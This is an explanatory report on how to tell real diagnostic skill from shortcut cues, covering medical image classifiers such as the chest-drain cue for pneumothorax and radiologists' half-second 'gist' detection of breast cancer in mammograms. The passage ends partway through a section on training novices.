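# Telling diagnostic skill from shortcut cues in people and models that read medical images

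## What it means for a classifier to have learned a disease

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an X-ray, scan or photograph and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Instead, developers give the network thousands of images with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a training procedure adjusts it until its scores match the labels. Radiologists also learn partly from cases. We can know that a network or a radiologist is usually correct without knowing what their answers depend on.

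Take pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has got between it and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube shows up on the X-ray. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They chose the images so that three quarters of those with pneumothorax showed a drain and three quarters of those without it showed none. Then they tested the network on new images in which drain and disease always went together, and it reached an AUC of 0.995. (AUC is the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

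Two different rules would produce that score. One is "answer pneumothorax if the lung has come away from the chest wall", and the other is "answer pneumothorax if there is a drain". The two rules agree on every one of those test images, so more images of the same kind would not show which one the network had learned. Kina and Petersen tested it on images of collapsed lungs without drains and of drains without collapsed lungs. The AUC fell to 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Given one image of each kind, the network scored the one without a collapsed lung higher about 77 times in 100. The AUC is approximate, because there were only 100 test images and most of the drain labels came from an automatic detector that makes mistakes, but no plausible error would raise it to a passing score.

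### Why a held-out test cannot settle it

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, a random part of their data that they set aside before training. This catches a network that has only memorised its training images. It does not catch one that relies on a shortcut such as a tube visible in the image, because the hospital's habits link the tube to the disease in both parts of the data.

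In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position. Most people would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

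Real cues seldom match the disease perfectly, but the exceptions often fail to expose a model that relies on the cue. If pneumothorax is more likely at a given hospital when a drain is visible, a network that uses both the drain and the lung will outscore one that uses the lung alone on any test from that hospital. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a structural failure, in which the rule with the best held-out score has to include the cue.

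They study a different failure, which they call underspecification. The data may well allow a sound rule, but many rules score equally well, and training arrives at one of them more or less by chance. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, and varied only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The ten AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard held-out test (one-sided p = 0.007, though with only 287 images from the new camera). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras, meaning that their predicted risks matched the real frequency of disease about equally well, but plainly different calibration on the new one. A developer could not have used the held-out score to tell which of these networks training had produced.

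### Shortcuts, and a horse

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used it to group many known failures. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Shortcut learning is often compared to the older case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to small changes in posture and expression that the questioners did not know they were making. Even animal researchers have not fully learned to guard against such cues. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*,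 complained of still receiving manuscripts for review in which the experimenter watches the animal as it chooses.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) screened 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail, sorting the methods into those that detect shortcuts and those that reduce them. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report on shortcuts nor test for them. This seems to be a judgement about the wider field, since that rate can't be computed from 37 papers that are all about shortcuts.

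Researchers use several terms in this area interchangeably, so this report defines them separately. The **intended concept** is what the evaluator wants the reader or model to detect, normally the disease itself or tissue changes tied to it. A **spurious correlation** is a link in the data between an irrelevant feature and the label, whether or not any model uses it. A **shortcut cue** is a feature that a model uses and that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

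Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, formalize the same distinction between data and model. They call a correlation between the label and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. They trace such correlations to two origins, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove correlations of either origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time in front of water, and drains go with collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat them. Others come from how somebody collected the data, as when the sick patients come from one hospital and the healthy ones from another.

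The definition depends on the word "irrelevant", and a person has to decide what that covers. For example, software commonly removes the skull from brain scans before a network classifies them for Alzheimer's disease. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) presents evidence that this step leads networks to use brain volume, and likens the result to Clever Hans. Yet loss of brain volume is a well-established sign of Alzheimer's. Volume is irrelevant only to an evaluator who wants the network to detect something in the tissue itself, rather than any brain change that accompanies the disease.

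### In the data, in the network, in the answer

A cue can exist in the data, be encoded by a network, and be used by that network. These three facts are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. The drain exists as a cue if it appears on the film and correlates with the label. The network encodes it if someone can recover the drain's presence from the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that its last layer turns into an answer. The network uses it if the answer would change were the drain removed.

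A common way to test whether a disease network encodes another attribute is to freeze the network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict that attribute. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested for patients' self-reported race on CheXpert. The new layer predicted race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 from a disease network, 0.77 to 0.79 from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 from one with random weights. Earlier researchers had taken results like the first as a sign that disease networks use race, but the other two networks had never been trained on chest X-rays and so could not have learned to use race for diagnosis.

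A network must encode information such as a patient's race to use it in a diagnosis, but it can also encode that information without using it. Its last layer gives each internal feature a weight, and the weights for predicting disease can ignore everything that would help predict race. Glocker and colleagues ran further checks and found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, though they cautioned that their methods could miss weak links.

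Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested more directly whether networks use a cue. They trained networks on three tasks in which a cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. They also trained versions on rebalanced data, repeating the rare combinations of cue and label to weaken the link. They then measured each network's AUC, in percent, on the original test set, on a set where cue and label were unrelated, and on one where the link was reversed.

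| Task | Cue | Original test | Cue unrelated to label | Link reversed | Link reversed, rebalanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes | 96 | 95 | 88 | 97 |
| Fluid around the lung, chest X-ray | Patient's sex | 79 | 79 | 46 | 84 |
| Drusen (deposits under the retina), eye scan | Artificial image filter | 99 | 92 | 74 | 90 |

The chest X-ray row is the one to look at. A score of 79 on two different tests suggests a mediocre but honest detector. Reversing the link takes it to 46, slightly below chance. On the unrelated set the cue helps on about as many images as it hurts, and the average hides both. (The eye-scan figure of 74 varied by 15 points between training runs, so it deserves less trust.)

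The digit row shows that a network can encode a cue but hardly use it. After rebalanced training, Müller and Berens could still recover stroke thickness with 84% accuracy (chance is 50%) from the part of the representation that feeds the digit answer. Yet the network scored 97 when the link between thickness and digit label was reversed. A network also may not rely much on a cue that is present in the data. With digits, the methods for reducing shortcuts brought no substantial gain until the link between cue and label in training exceeded 85%.

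The pneumothorax network shows the opposite case, in which a network encodes a disease but gives it too little weight. Without changing the network, Kina and Petersen rescaled its scores separately for patients with and without drains, as though pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. On images where only the drain or only the disease was present, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The network had already encoded information about the lung, but the drain had outweighed it. On the easy images, where drain and disease were both present or both absent, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The repair also works only if somebody can say whether each new patient has a drain.

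### Measuring how well a reader separates two classes

Studies of human readers often report the measure d′ ("d-prime") where studies of models report AUC. When a reader calls each image normal or abnormal, the hit rate is the share of diseased images they call abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy images they call abnormal. Neither rate means much alone, since a reader who calls every image abnormal has a perfect hit rate.

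The standard model assumes that every image produces some strength of impression in the reader. For healthy images the strengths follow a bell curve. For diseased images they follow another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The reader answers "abnormal" whenever the impression passes some cut-off, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

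where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With 69% hits and 31% false alarms, z gives about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is about 1. Now let the same reader become more willing to say "abnormal", with 84% hits and 50% false alarms. The z values are about 1 and 0, and d′ is still about 1. The reader's leaning has changed and the ability to separate the classes has not.

AUC is the probability that a random diseased image gives a stronger impression of disease than a random healthy one. The difference between the two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so this probability is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. For a d′ of 1, this is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. The conversion assumes that the two bell curves have equal widths. Joining the single observed point to the corners of the graph with straight lines requires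 no bell curves but gives an area of only 0.69, so comparing a person's yes-or-no answers with a model's graded scores requires some care.

Neither number carries any information about where the impression comes from. A tube and a collapsed lung can produce the same d′.

### Three things people mean by genuine skill

Some people take having learned a disease to mean that the reader can point to the evidence. A radiologist circles the nodule; for a network, researchers compute a map of the pixels that most affected the score. This definition is appealing because a doctor can look at the marked area and agree or disagree. It works less well when the evidence is not confined to one area. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) stresses that networks can exploit cues that are not obvious to humans, and attributes such as age or sex may leave traces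 over much of an image.

Others mean that a classifier still performs well at new hospitals. An internal test uses new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses images from elsewhere. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation. Large, broadly trained models still need this check, since Kina and Petersen found the drain problem in a classifier built on a medical foundation model too.

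In the remaining sense, a classifier has learned a disease if its answer changes when the disease changes but not when an artifact does. Checking this requires an intervention test, in which someone alters one thing in the image, holds the rest fixed and measures how the score changes. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool for making them with chest X-rays, which combines an image generator with an image editor to produce altered versions of a real film. Holding the rest of the image fixed is difficult. A generator that has learned from films where drains accompany collapsed lungs might add traces of tubing when it adds the air around a collapsed lung.

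A person or model can meet some of these demands and fail others. A drain lies on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats, so a coarse map can highlight the right region even when the network is responding to the drain. That network may also do well at a new hospital if doctors there use drains in the same way. A network that recognises the hospital itself, as some pneumonia detectors did, would not do well there. Conversely, a network can respond to the lung and ignore the drain, yet do badly at a new hospital because the scanner there gives blurrier images. Radiologists can tell an abnormal mammogram from a normal one after half a second without being able to say where the abnormality is. They fail the demand to point, and only experiments can show whether they meet the other two.

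## Radiologists judging mammograms in half a second

In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed chest X-rays to experienced radiologists for 200 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the film. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1. Kundel and Nodine concluded that a radiologist first forms an impression of the whole film and notices that something departs from normal anatomy. This impression then guides the eyes to the places that need checking.

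Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981) found in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* that when radiologists saw an image only briefly, their success depended on how clearly a lung nodule (a small round growth) stood out from the anatomy around it. So they must have been responding at least partly to the nodule itself. Kundel also tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms (breast X-rays) and found that their eyes landed on two thirds of the cancers within the first second.

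In 2013 the psychologist Karla Evans and her collaborators reported that radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones after seeing them for a quarter of a second, while people without medical training did no better than chance. Later experimenters have taught novices, and even pigeons, to spot abnormality. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, put radiologists' sensitivity (d′) at about 0.7 for a quarter of a second and about 1 for two seconds. But when the radiologists had to click on the abnormality's location on a blank outline of the breasts, they did no better than random clicking.

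Evans's group proposed that the radiologists were responding to a global signal, meaning that information about disease is spread across the image and not confined to a visible lesion. They called the resulting impression the "gist of the abnormal". If they are right, a reader can have real information about a disease without being able to point to where it is. But a scanner's characteristic grain also covers the whole image, so a reader responding to the grain would also be unable to point to anything.

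### Four experiments on the source of the signal

In 2016 Evans, Haygood and colleagues, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, reported four experiments with 49 breast radiologists, who had read an average of over 7,000 cases each in the previous year. Each image appeared for half a second, then a white outline or a patch of visual noise replaced it to keep the radiologists from using an afterimage. They rated how abnormal the image looked on a scale of 0 to 100. In the first three experiments they also clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality, even if they thought there was none. To calculate d′, the researchers counted any rating on the abnormal side of 50 as an "abnormal" answer.

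The images came from 120 pairs of mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers left out obvious cancers and calcifications (bright specks of calcium) because it would be unsurprising if radiologists could spot these in half a second. The remaining cancers were subtle masses and architectural distortions, places where the tissue pulls out of its usual pattern without forming a distinct lump. They averaged 18 millimetres across.

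| What the radiologists saw | d′ against matching normal images |
|---|---|
| Both breasts of one woman, one breast with a lesion | 1.14 |
| A breast with a lesion beside a healthy woman's breast | 0.66 |
| A breast with a lesion beside another patient's lesion-free breast | 0.40 |
| A single breast with a lesion | 1.16 |
| A single breast, opposite the one with the lesion | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, unfiltered | 1.06 |
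| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse shading only | 0.26 |
| A small patch with the lesion in it | 1.47 |
| A lesion-free patch of the same breast | 0.33 |
| A patch of the opposite breast | 0.40 |

Radiologists normally compare a woman's two breasts because a difference between them can be a sign of cancer, and half a second might be enough to notice one. To test this, the researchers made mixed pairs, combining breasts from different women in both the normal and abnormal pairs so that asymmetry no longer distinguished them. The radiologists did worse but still beat chance. They also scored as well on single breasts, with nothing to compare, as they did on pairs, so they can detect abnormality without using symmetry, though it may help.

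One result from the mixed pairs fits badly with a global signal. Both breasts should have carried the signal when the second came from another cancer patient, but only one should have when it came from a healthy woman. Pairs from two patients should therefore have been easier to recognise as abnormal, yet the radiologists scored 0.40 on them and 0.66 on the others. The difference was not statistically significant and may be noise, given only 20 pairs of each kind, but it does not support a global signal.

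Breast density, the share of the breast made up of glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat, could also explain the results. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, so a radiologist might answer based on the image's overall whiteness. To check, two of the authors, both radiologists, graded the density of every image from 1 to 4. On the mixed pairs, a reader using only these grades would have reached a d′ of 0.47 or 0.34, close to the scores of the radiologists tested, so the scores on those pairs can't rule out density.

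The individual ratings are better evidence. If the radiologists had been judging density, they would have rated denser images as more abnormal, but the correlation between density and abnormality ratings was only 0.02 in the experiment with pairs and 0.06 in the one with single breasts. This is not conclusive either, because the two graders agreed only moderately (their grades correlated at 0.36 to 0.56), and noisy grades can hide a weak link. Evans and colleagues say that a larger experiment might find one.

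The filtering experiment is harder to explain by density. The researchers made two filtered versions of each mammogram. One kept only variations in brightness slower than 2 cycles (alternations of light and dark) per degree of the viewer's visual field, so it looked like a blurred photograph. The other kept only variations faster than 6 cycles per degree, so it showed edges and texture without the broad areas of light and dark. Density survives blurring, so if the radiologists had relied on it, they should have done well with the blurred version. They scored only 0.26 on that version, but did almost as well as usual on the one with fine detail.

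Glimpses of a lesion can't explain the radiologists' performance on the breast opposite the cancer or on lesion-free patches, because neither contained a lesion. In other images, the radiologists may have seen the lesion without being able to say afterwards where it was. The signal in the lesion-free patches was weak but clearly above zero, with 99.9% confidence intervals of 0.17 to 0.49 for the breast with the cancer and 0.21 to 0.58 for the opposite breast. Density grades were useless for these patches, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.49.

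### Adding up the patches

Each patch showed about an eighth of a breast. A patch with a d′ of 0.33 or 0.40 is nearly worthless alone, but a reader who takes in the whole breast has eight of them. Suppose that each patch produces an impression of abnormality that is higher by d, on average, in cancer patients than in healthy women, and that the impressions have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A reader who adds up n patches gets a total that differs by nd between the groups. If the patches vary independently of each other, their variances add up to n, so the standard deviation of the total is √n. The d′ for the whole is the difference divided by the standard deviation:

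d′ = nd / √n = d√n

The signal grows in proportion to the number of patches, n, but the noise grows only with √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of √n. For eight patches that factor is 2.83, which raises 0.33 to 0.93 and 0.40 to 1.13.

Evans and colleagues compared these figures with the d′ of 1.0 to 1.2 for whole breasts and concluded that the scattered signal was strong enough in principle to explain the results. They added that a whole-breast score below the prediction would suggest that the patches are not entirely independent. But the whole breasts in that comparison contained lesions, so radiologists should have scored higher on them than eight lesion-free patches would predict. The breast opposite a cancer is a better comparison. Its patches predict a d′ of 1.13, but the radiologists scored 0.59.

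For breasts with a lesion, radiologists also scored below what the best possible combination of patches would give. When independent patches differ in strength, that combination has a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of the patches' squared d′ values. One patch at 1.47 and seven at 0.33 give 1.71, while the radiologists scored 1.16.

Correlation between patches would explain the gap. If one part of a woman's breast looks odd for some harmless reason, the rest of it probably looks odd as well, and then a second patch partly repeats the first. With a correlation of ρ between any two patches, the variance of the total rises from n to n(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and the formula becomes

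d′ = d√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The correlation between patches, ρ, has to be about 0.38 to get from 0.40 for a patch to 0.59 for the whole opposite breast. Eight patches would then provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Some correlation is expected, since all the patches come from the same woman, exposure and machine.

The shortfall could also come from how the readers saw the images. They could look straight at a single patch, but most of a whole breast falls in peripheral vision, which is poor at the fine detail where Evans and colleagues found the signal. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on correlated patches, and both may well be true.

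### Mammograms from before the cancer was visible

If tissue without a lesion carries a signal, the signal might be there before any lesion appears. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested this by showing 23 breast readers in Australia and New Zealand 200 images of single breasts, again for half a second each. Eighty were prior images, meaning mammograms that doctors had read as normal, from women found to have cancer at their next screening two years later. Experts could see signs of the cancer in hindsight in 40 of these but not in the other 40. The remaining images were 40 cancers, 40 breasts opposite a cancer and 40 normal breasts.

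Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues repeated the test with 39 readers but left out the opposite breasts (*Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 2023). Each reader rated the same images twice, about seven weeks apart. The table gives Brennan and colleagues' median AUCs as d′, converted with the equal-width formula, so that they can be compared with the 2016 experiments.

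| Compared with normal images | Brennan and colleagues, median AUC | Same, as d′ | Gandomkar and colleagues, mean AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| Prior image, signs visible in hindsight | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60, 0.61 |
| Breast opposite a cancer | 0.64 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Prior image, no visible sign | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.54, 0.59 |

The result for the opposite breast is close to the 0.59 that Evans and colleagues found with different readers and images. The result for prior images without visible signs is striking but very small. Still, 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, which would be very unlikely if they were all guessing.

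Evans, Kulpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, tested 59 expert readers on mammograms taken three years before the cancer became visible. A news report, AuntMinnie's *Radiologists 'get the gist' of cancer in breast images*, gives AUCs of 0.54 for both American and British radiologists and 0.53 for British radiographers. The effect has appeared repeatedly at about this size.

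A few unusual images might explain so small an effect. Brennan and colleagues removed the two prior images with the highest ratings, and the readers still beat chance (p = 0.004). Gandomkar and colleagues removed the top ten of 40, and the median AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.50. This is a harsh test, because even if readers rated prior and normal images exactly alike, removing the top quarter from only one group would push the AUC below 0.5. A fall to 0.50 is therefore compatible with a weak signal in many of the images.

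When readers rated the same images twice, the typical reader's two rounds had an intraclass correlation of only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure for agreement between different readers was 0.31. But when the researchers averaged all 39 readers' ratings of each image, the averages from the two rounds agreed at 0.96. Individual impressions are therefore noisy, but most of the readers respond to a stable property of the images. The averages don't show whether that property is related to cancer.

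Whether a mammogram has "no visible sign" of cancer also depends on who or what is reading it. *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance*, a 2026 news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Swedish study of three detection programs. The software could detect signs of about 20% of the cancers some six years before diagnosis. Programs of this type usually look for suspicious spots. Some of the prior images that experts judged clean may therefore have contained a faint local sign, and readers could have responded to that rather than to the tissue as a whole.

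Brennan and colleagues tried to rule out such a lucky glimpse. They reasoned that it should happen more often with large lesions and with lesions near the centre of the screen, where the readers were looking, but found that the ratings did not depend on lesion size or position. This check used only the two best readers and 40 images in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Whether the first glance carries a location

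Kundel's theory predicts that a radiologist who has just seen an abnormal mammogram for a fraction of a second should have some idea where to look, because the first impression serves to guide the eyes. Under Evans's theory, the radiologist may know only that a careful search is worthwhile.

In the 2016 experiment with pairs of breasts, 21% of the clicks on abnormal images landed in the right region. The regions covered 18% of the breast area on average, so about 18% of random clicks would have landed there, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.196). Clicks on single breasts and on filtered images were no better than chance either.

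Carrigan and colleagues objected that a non-significant result is not evidence that the radiologists had no idea where the abnormality was. They ran their own test with 12 experienced readers and 160 images, half of which contained a single mass. They split the images by breast density, because dense tissue makes masses harder to see, and showed them for a quarter of a second or a full second. A random click would have been correct 4.4% of the time.

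| Breast density | Exposure | d′ | Clicks on the mass, when the reader had detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 ms | 2.39 | 35% |
| High | 250 ms | 0.44 | 11% |
| Low | 1,000 ms | 2.31 | 55% |
| High | 1,000 ms | 0.82 | 24% |

All four click rates were well above chance. Even in the hardest condition, dense breasts at a quarter of a second, the data were nearly 15 times more likely if readers had some knowledge of the location than if they had none. Many misses landed close to the mass. When the researchers accepted clicks within 27 millimetres of its edge, the 11% rate rose to 20%, against a chance level of 9%. Some other misses clustered on a harmless feature that resembled a mass, so those readers had seen something definite in the wrong place.

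This is good evidence that a glance can give a reader a mass's rough location, but not that it always does. Carrigan and colleagues argued that lucky guesses could explain the dense images on which readers correctly reported a mass but clicked elsewhere. A reader who sometimes reports a mass when there is none will also sometimes report one when a mass is present but they have not seen it. That counts as a correct detection, even though the reader clicks at random.

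The same reasoning gives a prediction for the 2016 experiment. A reader with a d′ of 1.14 and no bias towards either answer calls 72% of abnormal images and 28% of normal images abnormal. Suppose this reader detects a lesion only by seeing where it is, and otherwise guesses "abnormal" 28% of the time. To reach 72%, the reader must see the lesion in about 60% of the abnormal images, and correct guesses on the other 40% make up the rest. Including a few random clicks that land in the right region by chance, about 67% of all clicks should be in that region. Evans and colleagues observed 21%. Imprecise clicking is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because their regions were already generous.

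Carrigan and colleagues' hardest condition shows a smaller gap of the same kind. At a d′ of 0.44, lucky guesses should account for roughly half of the correct detections, so a reader who could locate every abnormality they truly detected would click within the enlarged region more than half the time. The average was 20%. This calculation is rough because it uses averages and each reader saw only 20 abnormal images in each condition. But it suggests that lucky guesses explain only part of the detection without location, even in data that Carrigan and colleagues collected to challenge the idea.

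The two groups also used different images. Carrigan and colleagues chose masses that had a definite location and averaged 27 millimetres. Some were benign, so a global signal of cancer could not have helped anyone find them. Evans and colleagues included architectural distortions, which have no clear edge to click on. Carrigan and colleagues accept that the dispute does not affect the results for opposite breasts and lesion-free patches, since those images contain no mass to locate.

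Both accounts can be true of the same glance. The review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* divides Kundel's first second into several processes. Attention can shift faster than the eyes, so it may reach a lesion before the first eye movement, and simple features such as "small, white and round" can draw it there. Both processes can work without a signal in the surrounding tissue, but they don't rule one out. The d′ for a breast with a cancer was about twice that for the opposite breast, so the lesion or the tissue near it evidently provides additional information.

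### Whether the signal could be an artifact

The 2016 experiments make symmetry, density and a glimpse of the lesion unlikely as full explanations, but they don't account for differences in how the images were made. If the cancer images came more often from one machine, or from a period when the hospital processed its images differently, the difference would affect both breasts and every patch, and it would make the patches correlate. It would probably lie in fine detail, and nobody could point to it. Evans and colleagues found these same properties, so their results can't distinguish diseased tissue from this kind of artifact.

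All the images Evans and colleagues used came from one hospital in Boston, so the readers can't have been telling one hospital from another. But they do not name the machines or describe matching the normal and abnormal images by machine, date or the woman's age. The machine could matter a good deal. Raat and Evans (2023) point out in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* that how well a tissue shows up depends on the machine, its settings, the image processing and even how hard the operator compresses the breast.

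Raat and Evans also cast some doubt on where in the image the signal lies, although they present their results as agreeing with the earlier ones. They showed filtered mammograms to 34 radiologists, after brightening the images and evening out their contrast. Removing everything coarser than 0.5 cycles per degree raised d′ for prior images by 0.65, and a cut-off of 1.5 raised it by 0.50. Cut-offs of 1 and 2 brought no such gain and lowered the overall score. This up-and-down pattern is odd, because each filter removes all that the milder ones do and more. Raat and Evans suggest that bands of useful detail alternate with bands of noise. The pattern could also be due to chance, as only 13 to 21 radiologists saw each filter.

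The later experiment also conflicts with the 2016 one, in which radiologists performed almost as well when they saw only detail finer than 6 cycles per degree. In the later experiment they saw everything finer than 2 cycles per degree, which is more of the image, yet their average d′ fell from 0.69 to 0.28. Differences in the image sets and processing may explain the conflict, but it is less certain that the signal is in fine detail than the first experiment suggested.

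In the studies from the Australian screening archive, image dates differ between groups. Brennan and colleagues took their images of cancers and opposite breasts from current screenings. They took their normal images from earlier ones, so that they could confirm that those women were still healthy two years later. Any change of equipment between the two rounds would help readers tell the cancers and opposite breasts from the normals. The prior images don't have this problem because they come from the earlier round, as the normals do. The effect for the prior images, the smallest in the study, is therefore the best controlled.

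Gandomkar and colleagues asked experienced radiologists to make sure that no normal image contained even a benign finding, but they required the prior images without visible signs only to have no overt sign of cancer. A cyst or a harmless lump could therefore remain in a prior image but not in a normal one, and readers who noticed it would seem to be predicting cancer. The results also do not fully confirm Brennan and colleagues' findings. The two papers list identical counts of density grades, lesion types and lesion positions for the image groups that they share, so the images appear to be the same. If they are, the new readers would have reproduced any effect of how the images happened to be selected, along with any real signal.

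The strongest reason to doubt that a scanner artifact explains the result is that the radiologists had no chance to learn one. A network trained on the Boston archive could learn from thousands of labelled examples that a certain grain goes with cancer there. The radiologists in three of the four 2016 experiments worked in the north of England and got no feedback after a few practice images, so they could not have learned a link specific to one American hospital. An artifact could mislead a network if one machine had taken more of the cancer images. To produce the radiologists' result, it would also require them to find that machine's images more suspicious for some unrelated reason. This second coincidence is possible, for example if a sharper image makes healthy tissue look busier.

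Independent evidence also suggests that tissue without a lesion can carry a real signal. *Going Beyond Conventional Mammographic Density to Discover Novel Mammogram-Based Predictors* recounts how John Wolfe showed in the 1970s that certain features of a cancer-free mammogram predicted which women would later develop the disease. Researchers later confirmed this for density in large screening populations, and have since used software that measures texture to look for other predictors. Brennan and colleagues also cite findings from ordinary screening. When radiologists had called women back because something seemed wrong but could not locate a cancer, those women had 1.4 to 6.6 times the usual risk of developing a large or aggressive cancer within the next three to ten years.

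If this is what radiologists sense, the gist may partly be a sign of cancer risk rather than of a cancer already present. A woman with cancer in one breast is more likely than other women to develop it in the other, so the opposite breast would show such a sign too. Sensing it counts as detecting the disease if the evaluator accepts tissue changes tied to cancer, but not if the evaluator wants the tumour itself detected.

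No one has yet identified what the radiologists are responding to. Evans and Kyle-Davidson (2024), in *What Makes up the Gist of Abnormality in Mammograms?*, compared the textures of normal and abnormal tissue and made artificial mammograms that exaggerated the differences. They then tested these images on a neural network, so the results don't show what affects a radiologist. A more direct test would show radiologists images of the same women from different machines, or match machine, date and age across the groups. None of the experiments described here did either.

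### What a d′ of 1 is worth in screening

A d′ of 1 with no leaning towards either answer means 69% hits and 31% false alarms. In an experiment where half the images are abnormal, 69% of the images that such a reader flags really are abnormal. Screening is different, because only about 0.3% of the women have cancer. Out of 100,000 women, 300 have it and 99,700 do not:

- The reader flags 69% of the 300, which is 207 women with cancer.
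- The reader also flags 31% of the 99,700, which is about 30,900 healthy women.

Only 207 of roughly 31,100 flagged women have cancer, so a flag raises a woman's probability of having cancer from one in 333 to about one in 150 (0.67%). Another 93 women with cancer are not flagged.

When a half-second reader is stricter, a larger share of the flagged women have cancer, but the reader misses more cancers. With the same d′ of 1, a reader who flags only 2.3% of healthy women catches 16% of the cancers, and about 2% of the flagged women have the disease. Evans and colleagues cite figures for ordinary reading in North America, which calls back about 10% of women and misses 20 to 30% of cancers. About 2% of the women called back therefore have cancer too, but ordinary reading finds 210 to 240 of the 300 cancers, while the strict half-second reader finds 48.

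For prior images without visible signs, the d′ of 0.2 corresponds to 54% hits and 46% false alarms, so a flag raises the odds of a future cancer by a factor of only about 1.2. Averaging several readers' judgments should help because it removes much of the individual noise. Brennan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.71 for these images by averaging their two best readers, but they chose those readers by their scores on the same images, so the figure is probably too high.

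A low rating after a half-second glance is weak evidence that a mammogram is free of cancer. Gandomkar and colleagues looked at the 20 images, out of 160, that each reader rated lowest in each session. On average, five were cancer cases and four were normal.

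## Untrained people and pigeons learning to spot abnormality

Radiologists learn from textbooks and colleagues as well as from images, so their half-second skill does not show what labelled images alone can teach. Researchers can study this with pigeons or with people who have never read a medical image. They show the learner an image, wait for an answer and give feedback on whether it was right, which is much the same information a neural network gets in training. Unlike the radiologists in the half-second experiments, a novice who sees thousands of labelled images from one archive can make the same mistake as a network and learn the archive's quirks instead of the signs of abnormality.

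### Nine sessions of mammograms

Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, tried to teach the gist of abnormality to 15 adults with no medical training. The participants worked online over nine sessions, one to three days apart, and saw about 6,470 single-breast mammograms with feedback. They rated each image from 0 to 100, and any rating above 50 counted as "abnormal". They then saw the true label and whether their rating was right, but were not told where to look or what to look for.

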